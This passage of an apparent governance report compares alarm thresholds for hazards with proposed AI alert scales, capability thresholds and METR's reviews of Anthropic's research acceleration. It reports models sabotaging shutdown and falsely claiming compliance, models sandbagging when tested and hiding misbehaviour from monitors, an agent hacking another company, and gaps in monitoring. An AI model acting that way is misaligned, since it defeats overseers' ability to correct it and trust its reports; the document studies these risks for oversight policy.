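The studies measure different things. Simmons and Sutter count casualties, while the surveys rely on what survivors remember doing or expect to do. Some studies use a county's official false alarm record, and others use people's impressions, which barely match it. The official record is also noisy. Counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had received about 13 tornado warnings on average in five years, so one or two tornadoes could change a county's false alarm ratio considerably, and this random variation can hide a real effect. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their own result, and only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part.

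Very frequent false alarms seem to reduce compliance somewhat, but the effect does not seem universal or large enough to justify withholding warnings in general. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that research generally shows people keep responding if they understand the basis for a warning. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed alarms as well as false ones lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future tornado warnings.

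The National Weather Service seems to have become more reluctant to issue tornado warnings after 2011. In May of that year, a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely warnings, and official reviews of that spring's tornadoes called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that the share of tornadoes warned of in advance fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016. Forecasters could still tell dangerous storms from harmless ones about as well as before, but they had apparently begun to require more evidence before issuing a warning. They also reduced how long warnings lasted.

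False alarms became less common, but Brooks and Correia's model implies that detection fell by about two percentage points for each point the false-alarm ratio fell. Detection fell most for weak tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter had estimated from earlier data that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading false alarms against missed tornadoes, so the change may have prevented no casualties. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated how much harm each kind of error does, and choosing the threshold properly requires those estimates.

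### Reasonable and careless alarms

A false alarm can be the right decision, as it was at the LaSalle nuclear plant in 2006, when staff could not yet confirm a full shutdown. Other false alarms are mistakes. In November 1979, simulated data that should never have reached live screens caused a false missile warning. In 2021, people in Texas received three alerts saying that the killer doll Chucky was on the loose, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

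By one test, a false alarm was careless if a quick, easy check would have exposed the error before anyone acted. It was reasonable if the evidence justified acting under the cost-loss rule and nobody could have improved that evidence in time. A long record of alarms can also reveal a bad threshold or poor forecasts. If an agency claims to act only when the probability of danger is at least 5%, but only one in 100 of its alarms is followed by danger, it is probably overestimating the probability.

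When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a justified warning of an event that did not happen, and 35% described a warning that had no good basis. A few of the second group thought officials had lied. The Weather Service had no routine way of telling the public afterwards that a warning had been false, or why. Explaining this would take little effort and might protect trust, though people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter.

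A warning policy can be worthwhile even if it produces many false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied the cost-loss rule to computer forecasts for five volcanoes. They estimate that acting on the forecasts at Ontake in Japan could have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. Closing hiking trails is a minor loss compared with the harm from the 2014 eruption, which left 63 people dead or missing. But the Ontake test includes only one eruption, and the researchers knew the outcome, whereas officials have to choose a threshold beforehand.

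Ardid and colleagues also show how to make frequent alarms easier to manage. Their forecasts fluctuate from day to day, so they keep an alert in force until the forecast has stayed below the threshold for several days. At Whakaari in New Zealand, a version of this rule would have had an alert in force on 7% of days between 2015 and 2020, including the days before the fatal eruption.

### Why officials wait

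The cases suggest several reasons for delay, which often occur together:

- People see the cost of acting but not the harm that acting prevents. Banks complain about a higher capital buffer at once, while nobody can point to the crisis it averted.
- Officials fear blame for a false alarm, as American volcanologists did after businesses closed at Mammoth Lakes.
- The affected party applies pressure, or officials expect it to. WHO staff worried in 2014 that governments would treat an Ebola declaration as a hostile act.
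- Groups wait until everyone agrees, as supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did while the bank deteriorated.
- Officials want certainty. WHO waited for undeniable evidence of community spread before declaring phase 6 in 2009.
- The only formal alarm seems too drastic, which helped to divide WHO's committee over COVID-19 in January 2020.

The cost-loss rule shows how strongly blame can distort a decision. In the earlier example, evacuating a coast costs $20 million (C) and prevents $400 million of harm (B), so officials should act at 5%. Now suppose that the official in charge also expects a personal cost, K, if the hurricane goes elsewhere. That cost arises only with probability 1 − p, so the official will act when

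p × B > C + (1 − p) × K, which means p > (C + K)/(B + K).

If the official fears blame as much as $100 million of public losses, the threshold becomes 120/500, or 24%. The official may also expect to answer for only half the harm from a missed alarm, perhaps because others would share the blame. B then counts as $200 million, and the threshold rises to 120/300, or 40%. At a 20% chance of a strike, this official would wait, even though waiting has an expected cost of $80 million and evacuating costs $20 million.

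An organization can create this bias by what it chooses to measure. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, had an official target for tornado false alarms and reported missing it in 2005. NOAA had found in its own surveys that emergency managers and the media would tolerate more false alarms in return for earlier and more accurate warnings.

Blame can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which mistake other people will notice and punish. If an official expected blame for a missed hurricane to add the equivalent of $600 million to the loss, and expected none for a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 20/1,000, or 2%. American officials had a similar reason to leave the terrorism colour code at yellow for years.

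The costs may also fall on people who gain little from the precaution. At Whakaari, tour companies would have lost revenue with each closure, while most of the benefit would have gone to visitors. The companies had a strong incentive to lobby against closures, and future visitors could not organize to argue in favor of closing.

### Remedies and their costs

Automatic triggers address the problem of blame most directly, because nobody has to choose to raise the alarm. But they work only as well as the measurement behind them. Prompt corrective action, for example, had little measurable effect on losses because capital fell too late to trigger early action. People also have an incentive to manage the figure that sets off a fixed trigger. The one-way discretion used at nuclear plants is a compromise, but it loses some accuracy because human judgment can only add false alarms, not remove them.

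Another option is to let officials wait but make them explain why. This adds little work, and it makes inaction a decision that somebody has to defend. Its effect depends heavily on the default, however, as the capital buffer's long period at zero showed. If a public explanation might start a bank run, officials could explain their decision to a closed committee at the time and to the public later.

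Intermediate levels help when officials hesitate because the only alarm is drastic. Their main drawbacks are that people get used to them, as tour operators apparently did with level 2 at Whakaari, and that a divided committee may settle on the middle level when it should choose the top one. They can also confuse people. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which adding the probability of a tornado to a warning improved understanding and trust, but colour-coding led to several misunderstandings.

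Having someone independent decide whether to raise an alarm reduces pressure from those the alarm would hurt. But outsiders usually learn of a problem later than insiders, and they may still need the affected party's help, as WHO does. In the nuclear arrangement, the operator declares and an independent regulator checks the records. This keeps decisions fast, but it requires a regulator with full access to those records and the power to punish delay.

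Safeguards that stay in place in ordinary times, as the capital buffer now does in several countries, reduce the need for a timely alarm, but people pay for them every year. If a disaster that would cost $400 million has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a permanent safeguard that prevents it is worth at most $4 million a year. That may be enough for spare hospital equipment or sea walls, but no town can stay evacuated permanently, so the most disruptive measures will always need an alarm.

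Rehearsals make officials more familiar with declaring an alert and reveal plans that don't work. Few countries had rehearsed their pandemic plans before swine flu exposed the plans' weaknesses in 2009. Exercises take up staff time and can cause false alarms, as the simulated attack did at NORAD. They also leave out much of what makes officials hesitate, because nobody loses money or a job over a drill. An exercise could include some of that pressure by making the official defend an evacuation to angry residents after the hurricane has missed.

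## Alert levels and thresholds for AI so far

Researchers have proposed several alert systems for AI, but most of the thresholds in use so far are ones AI companies wrote for themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better ones.

### A scale for loss of control

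In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a scale for *loss of control*, which occurs when an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The signals are seven kinds of behaviour: scheming (secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate), manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing an unintended goal, and drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

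| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, white | No sign of these behaviours in research or in use |
| 1, green | Behaviours seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, yellow | Several research findings on the same behaviour; isolated incidents in systems people use |
| 3, orange | Consistent incidents across different uses; two or more behaviours in the same system; behaviours becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
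| 4, red | Widespread incidents; three or more behaviours in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, black | Controls have failed, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The institute cites DEFCON, WHO's pandemic phases, Britain's terrorism threat levels and an American scale for cyber incidents as models. But it doesn't specify who would declare a level on its own scale or what the response to any level should be. It also declines to state the current level, which it considers outside the scope of its research.

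The conditions for each level are hard to apply. The institute reports that all seven behaviours have appeared in deployed systems as well as in experiments, which rules out levels 0 and 1. Choosing between the higher levels is harder because the institute joins many of the conditions with "and/or". In a Palisade Research experiment that the institute describes, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models in these tests also claimed to have complied while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown. One condition for level 3 is that the same system shows two of the seven behaviours, but behaviour seen only in a laboratory belongs at level 1. Staff at a nuclear plant have to settle such questions within 15 minutes, and would struggle to do so with these definitions.

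The scale is also a lagging indicator, because it rises mainly as incidents accumulate. The institute warns that by level 4 the systems involved may already be widely used.

### A capital buffer for AI

A scheme modelled on bank regulation would use numbers instead. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes it for the systems that AI companies use internally, which are often their most capable and which few laws cover. Riskier systems would need larger "buffers", in the form of more testing, independent audits and tighter restrictions. The main measure of risk is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

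ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the autonomy of the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, where 1 is the reach of the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Its ECAR is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the agent's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach 0.25. The scheme uses these upper values, which give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. This gives the company a reason to disclose more, since it might then face lighter requirements.

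A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives less weight to testers who work for the company or have limited access. The agent's 1,680 hours count as only 588, short of the 1,000 its tier requires. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent falls short on that too. Until an independent audit, the company would have to stop the agent from writing to systems that feed its products and could not give it more users or tools.

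Mehta proposes an industry-wide Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast ECAR is rising across the most important developers and supplemented by test results on dangerous capabilities and autonomous tasks. Like the credit-to-GDP gap in banking, the index would be the reference point for guided discretion. Officials would tighten requirements when capabilities surged and relax them in calmer periods.

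A weakness of the index is that A and R measure each system against the industry leader. If another company released a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the research agent's autonomy score would halve, and its ECAR would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵ even on the cautious values. The agent would leave the strictest tier without having become any safer. If every company's systems gained autonomy at the same rate, the scores would not change, and ECAR would reflect only the growth in computation. Officials would have to detect the surge in autonomy from the supplementary test results.

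Nobody has piloted any of these metrics, and Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrative. The proposal is for a voluntary pilot run by two US agencies, neither of which can demand reports of AI incidents.

### When to alert other countries

An AI incident in one country may need a response from several. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose eight checks, which an official would go through in order:

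1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within the scope of the system, which leaves out military uses, for example?
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the developer's control, or a developer losing control of a model? If so, the official escalates it immediately.
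4. Should it count on its own or as part of a pattern of related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. If the harm is below the threshold, does containing it still require countries to work together?
7. Could irreversible harm have consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a risk to other developers or countries? If so, it justifies an alert even though nobody was harmed.

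The third check triggers an alarm before anyone has confirmed harm. A company that discovers that its model has been stolen usually cannot see what the thieves do with it, so requiring evidence of harm might delay the alarm until it is too late to act. WHO's definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) similarly requires a risk of international spread rather than confirmed spread.

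Gomez and Machado compared their checks with the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. They found that developers could fail to report serious incidents under rules that require confirmed harm or consider each incident separately. Legal wording can also make a threshold hard to apply quickly. For example, one threshold in the AI Act depends on whether an incident infringed obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, which a company's engineers would struggle to determine overnight.

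Any system that relied on developers would miss some incidents. Some influence campaigns run by governments left no trace in the developers' own systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

### Plans made in advance

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, set the most widely used thresholds. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability that a developer or government has said in advance will call for stronger safeguards or notice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that had published policies with such thresholds by December 2025. Eight others had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies but had not done so.

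Developers have acted on these thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a weapons-related threshold. This decision resembles the precautionary declaration at the LaSalle nuclear plant in 2006.

Zhang and colleagues want China to make such policies compulsory and fit them into its general emergency management system. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and recovery. Under the proposal, developers would set thresholds and safeguards during preparation and test models against them during monitoring. The phases are steps in a sequence and don't rank how serious a danger is, so they are not alert levels in themselves.

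Guidelines issued by a Chinese national standards committee in September 2025 define four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI. These levels classify an incident once it has begun, as the international nuclear scale does. A voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, is closer to an early warning. Under it, developers add protection and oversight as a model approaches a "yellow line", and crossing a "red line" can stop the model's further development or release.

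A company's policy normally covers only its own actions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that governments, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure also need to know one another's plans. Experiments modelled on climate change suggest why. When players do not know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they stop contributing to preventing the catastrophe, even if everyone would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to contribute too little.

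Mengesha proposes a registry kept by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. Each organization would file the trigger that would make it act, the actions it would take and the resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Organizations might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

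The registry would add the prescribed responses that the institute's scale lacks, without requiring everyone to agree on how likely a disaster is. But the bonds would work only if someone independent could confirm that a trigger had been met, and the organization that set the trigger will often have most of the evidence.

### What the law requires

The AI laws that Zhang and colleagues compare contain deadlines and tiers, but none sets a public alert level for AI.

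| Rule | Graded element | Reporting deadline for serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish their own thresholds and safeguards | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
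| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It also asks developers to estimate when they will reach their higher tiers, which could give governments time to prepare. But each developer writes its own tiers, so one company's third tier may correspond to another's second, and the tiers can't be combined into a single level for the whole industry.

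The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, treats loss of control as something the Department of Energy may need to evaluate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the bill lists behaviours that amount to a loss-of-control scenario, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism. The definition does not distinguish between degrees of severity.

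### Anthropic's research threshold

The clearest test of an AI threshold so far comes from Anthropic's safety policy. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold for AI research automation. The company rewrote the threshold in *Version 3.1* (2026) and had tightened it by *Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | When the company meets the threshold |
|---|---|
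| 3.0, February 24 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one |
| 3.1, April 2 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Or it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend could lead to still faster progress |
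| 3.4, July 8 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, and still faster progress must seem likely |

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they bring a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate, because progress also depends on other things.

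The word "expect" lets the company raise the alarm before progress has doubled. The later changes make it harder to raise the alarm early, because they require more evidence. A company that can rewrite a threshold as it gets closer can also postpone the alarm, which a bank regulated under prompt corrective action cannot do. Vague thresholds do need refining, though, and Anthropic publishes each change after its board approves it.

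Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the risk reports that cover this question. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Crossing the threshold has few definite consequences. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. If the company has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It plans further measures, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, but describes its roadmap as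 public goals rather than firm commitments.

An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped this commitment. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

### What outside evaluators found

In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, criticized the evidence in Anthropic's first risk report. The February report had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

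Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents and its answer choices were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, the report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

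By August, the question was how close AI had come to doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

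METR also made a longer investigation. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which METR published on November 5:

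| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Pace on Anthropic's index of test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
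| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration. They also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and research also involves choosing what to work on and judging results that no test can score.

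Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, telling METR that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, so the public has an independent opinion but lacks the evidence to dispute it.

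### The declaration of November 10

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. Companies file an S-1 with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

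Anthropic therefore raised the alarm itself, based on a forecast. The forecast mattered partly because AI had not yet doubled the rate of progress, according to a rough calculation from METR's figures. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the earlier one, which means AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). The true effect would be larger if AI was already helping significantly before October 2025. Given this uncertainty, a company that insisted on observing a doubling could have waited many more months.

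Declaring early was reasonable under the cost-loss rule because a declaration mainly requires an outside review, a small burden compared with the harm that uncontrolled acceleration might do. The mild response may also have made the declaration easier. A company that had to stop training models at the same threshold would have had a much stronger reason to dispute the evidence.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause, and the policy gives no government a role in what happens next. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027. If that report covers a model over the threshold and has significant redactions, the policy requires a full external review. METR had already reviewed the research section of the August report without such a requirement, so the requirement may change little in practice.

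The policy also has only one threshold for AI research automation. Version 3.4 acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards.

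## Where the comparison with AI fails

Critics of applying these alert systems to AI say that it differs too much from reactors, epidemics or banks for the same rules to work. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found several recurring objections: software is intangible and hard to monitor, private companies lead the work, progress is faster, and governments lack a shared view of the danger like the one they had after the bombing of Hiroshima.

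Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when nobody can copy the policy. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence, examples of radical plans that governments seriously considered, and warnings about what fails. Many scholars think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle because software is much harder to track than nuclear material, and Hatz counts that as a lesson. She found the most optimism in work on domestic safety regulation, which draws partly on the rules for nuclear power plants.

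This defence works for borrowing ideas, but a government that wants to copy a threshold or a reporting duty needs a closer match between AI and the original field, at least in the features that make the rule work. Any of seven differences could make a borrowed rule fail, though some are more serious than others.

### Who holds the evidence

Scientists who monitor a volcano can gather evidence themselves, but an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own models, and its most capable ones are often unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer works once the internal models from METR's November study of Anthropic are included.

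According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that study's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped outsiders judge whether progress is likely to keep accelerating. METR had full access, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it.

Nuclear plants and banks report on themselves, as AI developers do, and WHO relies on governments that would often rather not report an outbreak. Nuclear and bank reports are more trustworthy because inspectors can enter the sites and read the records, and because late or false reports bring penalties. AI developers mostly admit outsiders by choice. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from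 Redwood Research, another safety organization. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Inspection is evidently feasible, but either company could refuse the next visit. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full November study, which would not require a new law.

Legislators could therefore remove much of this difference, but they could do less about a problem Mehta raises in listing the limits of the banking analogy. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can catch many false entries because they leave the two sides unequal. An AI model's measured abilities have no such fixed relation to its real ones, so an inspector would have to run tests as well as check records. Computer chips are easier to count, and some of the works in Hatz's review favour controlling them much as governments control fissile material. But a count of chips reveals little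 about what a model can do, and anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

### Companies and models that adapt

Unlike rising magma, companies change their behaviour when they near an alert threshold. Mehta fears that AI developers will rush past a milestone before stricter rules apply, or conceal that they have reached it.

Bank regulators know this problem well because large banks may use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and a bank that picks favourable assumptions needs less capital. Under the latest Basel standards, the result cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4 billion.

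Mehta proposes something similar for AI. Regulators would publish rules for scoring a model's autonomy and reach, written so that any trained evaluator would apply them in the same way. Companies would disclose the score under those rules along with their own score, and auditors could check any gap between the two. This should work reasonably well against a company that slightly adjusts its figures in its own favor.

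Graded alerts work less well when the AI model itself can distort the evidence behind them. Researchers have found that some models, unlike reactors or balance sheets, behave differently when they detect a test, and may deliberately do worse. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped evaluators conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but the approach would need considerable work as models improved. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems.

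The floor works for banks because the standard method does not depend on the bank's own model. For AI, the standard method would probably include another test, which the AI being tested might also detect. Evaluators could let a strong result raise the alert level but require other evidence before a weak result lowers it. This resembles the rule at a nuclear plant, where the emergency director is free to choose a higher level but not a lower one. It would also produce more false alarms.

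### No record to learn from

The Basel Committee set the thresholds for its buffer using 24 banking crises, and Winson and colleagues compared volcano alerts with 194 eruptions. There is no comparable list of AI catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how often a given threshold would raise a false alarm.

A short record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster had a 25% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten quiet years in a row would still be almost 6%, so ten quiet years would not rule out that level of risk at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, which is a poor assumption for a technology that keeps improving.

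Nuclear regulators introduced the emergency classes after only one serious accident at an American power plant. They could still write sensible thresholds because engineers understood how an accident would unfold, from lost cooling to damaged fuel to a leak. AI researchers have not agreed on any such sequence for AI.

AI harms lack agreed categories. Mengesha observes that they often have blurrier boundaries than nuclear incidents or outbreaks. For example, a cyberattack might undermine safety procedures in a biology laboratory, and psychological harm might build up slowly among vulnerable users. An official would have to decide which scale applied before grading either one. Mengesha adds that older alert systems improved through decades of practice, whereas AI alert systems may have to work before the first disaster.

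Near misses can fill part of the gap. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and surprised OpenAI, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). METR published proposals that month for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, and its president gave the Senate written testimony about them in September. Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. That would make it harder to leave out the embarrassing ones.

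American nuclear plants build up a record of near misses through their Unusual Events. A count of near misses can show how often safeguards fail at each step towards a catastrophe, though it cannot give the probability of the catastrophe itself. A similar count for AI may go out of date quickly, because next year's models may fail in different ways.

This uncertainty also gives companies a reason to avoid firm commitments. Mengesha points out that false alarms would bring pressure to relax the rules, while missed warnings would let harm accumulate. A company that cannot tell which mistake its threshold will produce may prefer a trigger that leaves room for interpretation.

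### Levels that only rise

AI capabilities do not recede the way outbreaks, credit booms and most volcanic unrest do. A company that withdrew a model would still know how to build it, and people with copies of a published model could keep using it. An alert level based only on capability would therefore rise to the top of the scale and stay there. People would then learn little from it, just as Americans learned little from a terrorism alert that stayed at yellow for years.

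In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models are those that act against their developers' intentions. According to a report carried by the trading platform Webull, the company thought its existing arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty. It was also acting as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons.

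Stand-down has a different meaning at nuclear plants. A reactor's fuel stays dangerous, but the plant is usually outside any emergency class because the classes track whether its protections are working. A British bank's stage can likewise fall when the bank repairs its finances, even if it remains just as large. An AI level could measure the danger that remains after safeguards, and officials would lower it when developers demonstrated better safeguards. Anthropic's misalignment rating is already closer to this because it concerns risk rather than ability.

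The weakness of this approach is that a company that wants a lower alert level has a strong incentive to overrate its own safeguards. METR's visitors found gaps in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI within three weeks, so officials should not lower a level on a company's word alone.

Mehta would also relax requirements when capabilities grow more slowly, partly because rules that visibly loosen are more likely to survive a change in politics. Slower progress may justify fewer urgent tests of new systems, but it is a poor reason to weaken the protection around existing ones, which do not become safer when their successors are delayed.

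### When an alarm pays

The volcano notice at Mammoth Lakes drove customers away, but a company that announces its AI has become dangerously capable may attract them. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's own technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same document as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, at the core of the business plan. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its research threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it announced that it had. Policymakers could take that announcement as a warning, while investors could take it as a sign that the plan was working.

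Critics have accused Anthropic of using safety warnings as marketing. When it limited access to its Claude Mythos model to about 40 chosen companies because of the model's hacking abilities, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was among those who alleged "regulatory capture", according to Entrepreneur. WHO faced a similar accusation in 2009, because vaccine makers profited when it declared phase 6, its highest pandemic alert. A motive does not show that either warning was false, and a company that holds back a product gives up some sales.

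The cost-loss rule shows how far such a motive could distort an alarm. Suppose raising the alarm brings the declarer a gain, G, whether or not the danger is real. Acting is then worthwhile when p × B > C − G, so the threshold falls from C/B to (C − G)/B. In the coast example, where C is $20 million and B is $400 million, a gain of $15 million would lower the threshold from 5% to 1.25%. With a gain of more than $20 million, the declarer would raise the alarm at any probability.

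Companies may exaggerate if an alarm brings only publicity, but they are more likely to keep quiet if it stops a product's release. Keeping quiet is the usual worry at nuclear plants and banks. An alarm is more believable when raising it hurts the company, but that also makes companies slower to raise it, so confirmation by an independent body is a better safeguard. Securities law helps a little, because investors can sue a company that misleads them, but prospectuses list so many risks that readers may learn little from one more.

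An alarm can also spur rivals, as a military alert can. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, so one company's crossing could weaken protection at another. The capital buffer offers a partial remedy, because it applies to all banks that lend in a country, including foreign ones. An AI alert that bound every developer in a country would remove much of their reason to race each other. It would not bind developers abroad unless their governments agreed to match it, as the Basel rules require for banks.

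### What a level would call for

When a nuclear plant declares a General Emergency, officials choose between sheltering people and evacuating them. For AI, Mengesha finds no agreed path for escalation and no common knowledge of how the major organizations would act once their own triggers were met. Mehta adds that AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Central banks can still supply banks with money if capital buffers fail, but nobody has a comparable tool for an AI system that has spread out of control.

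Developers have some responses of their own. OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August 2026, after internal tests put the model over the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems in response to the Hugging Face hack. The gap is larger outside the companies, where governments, cloud providers and rival developers have few agreed actions to take when a developer raises an alarm.

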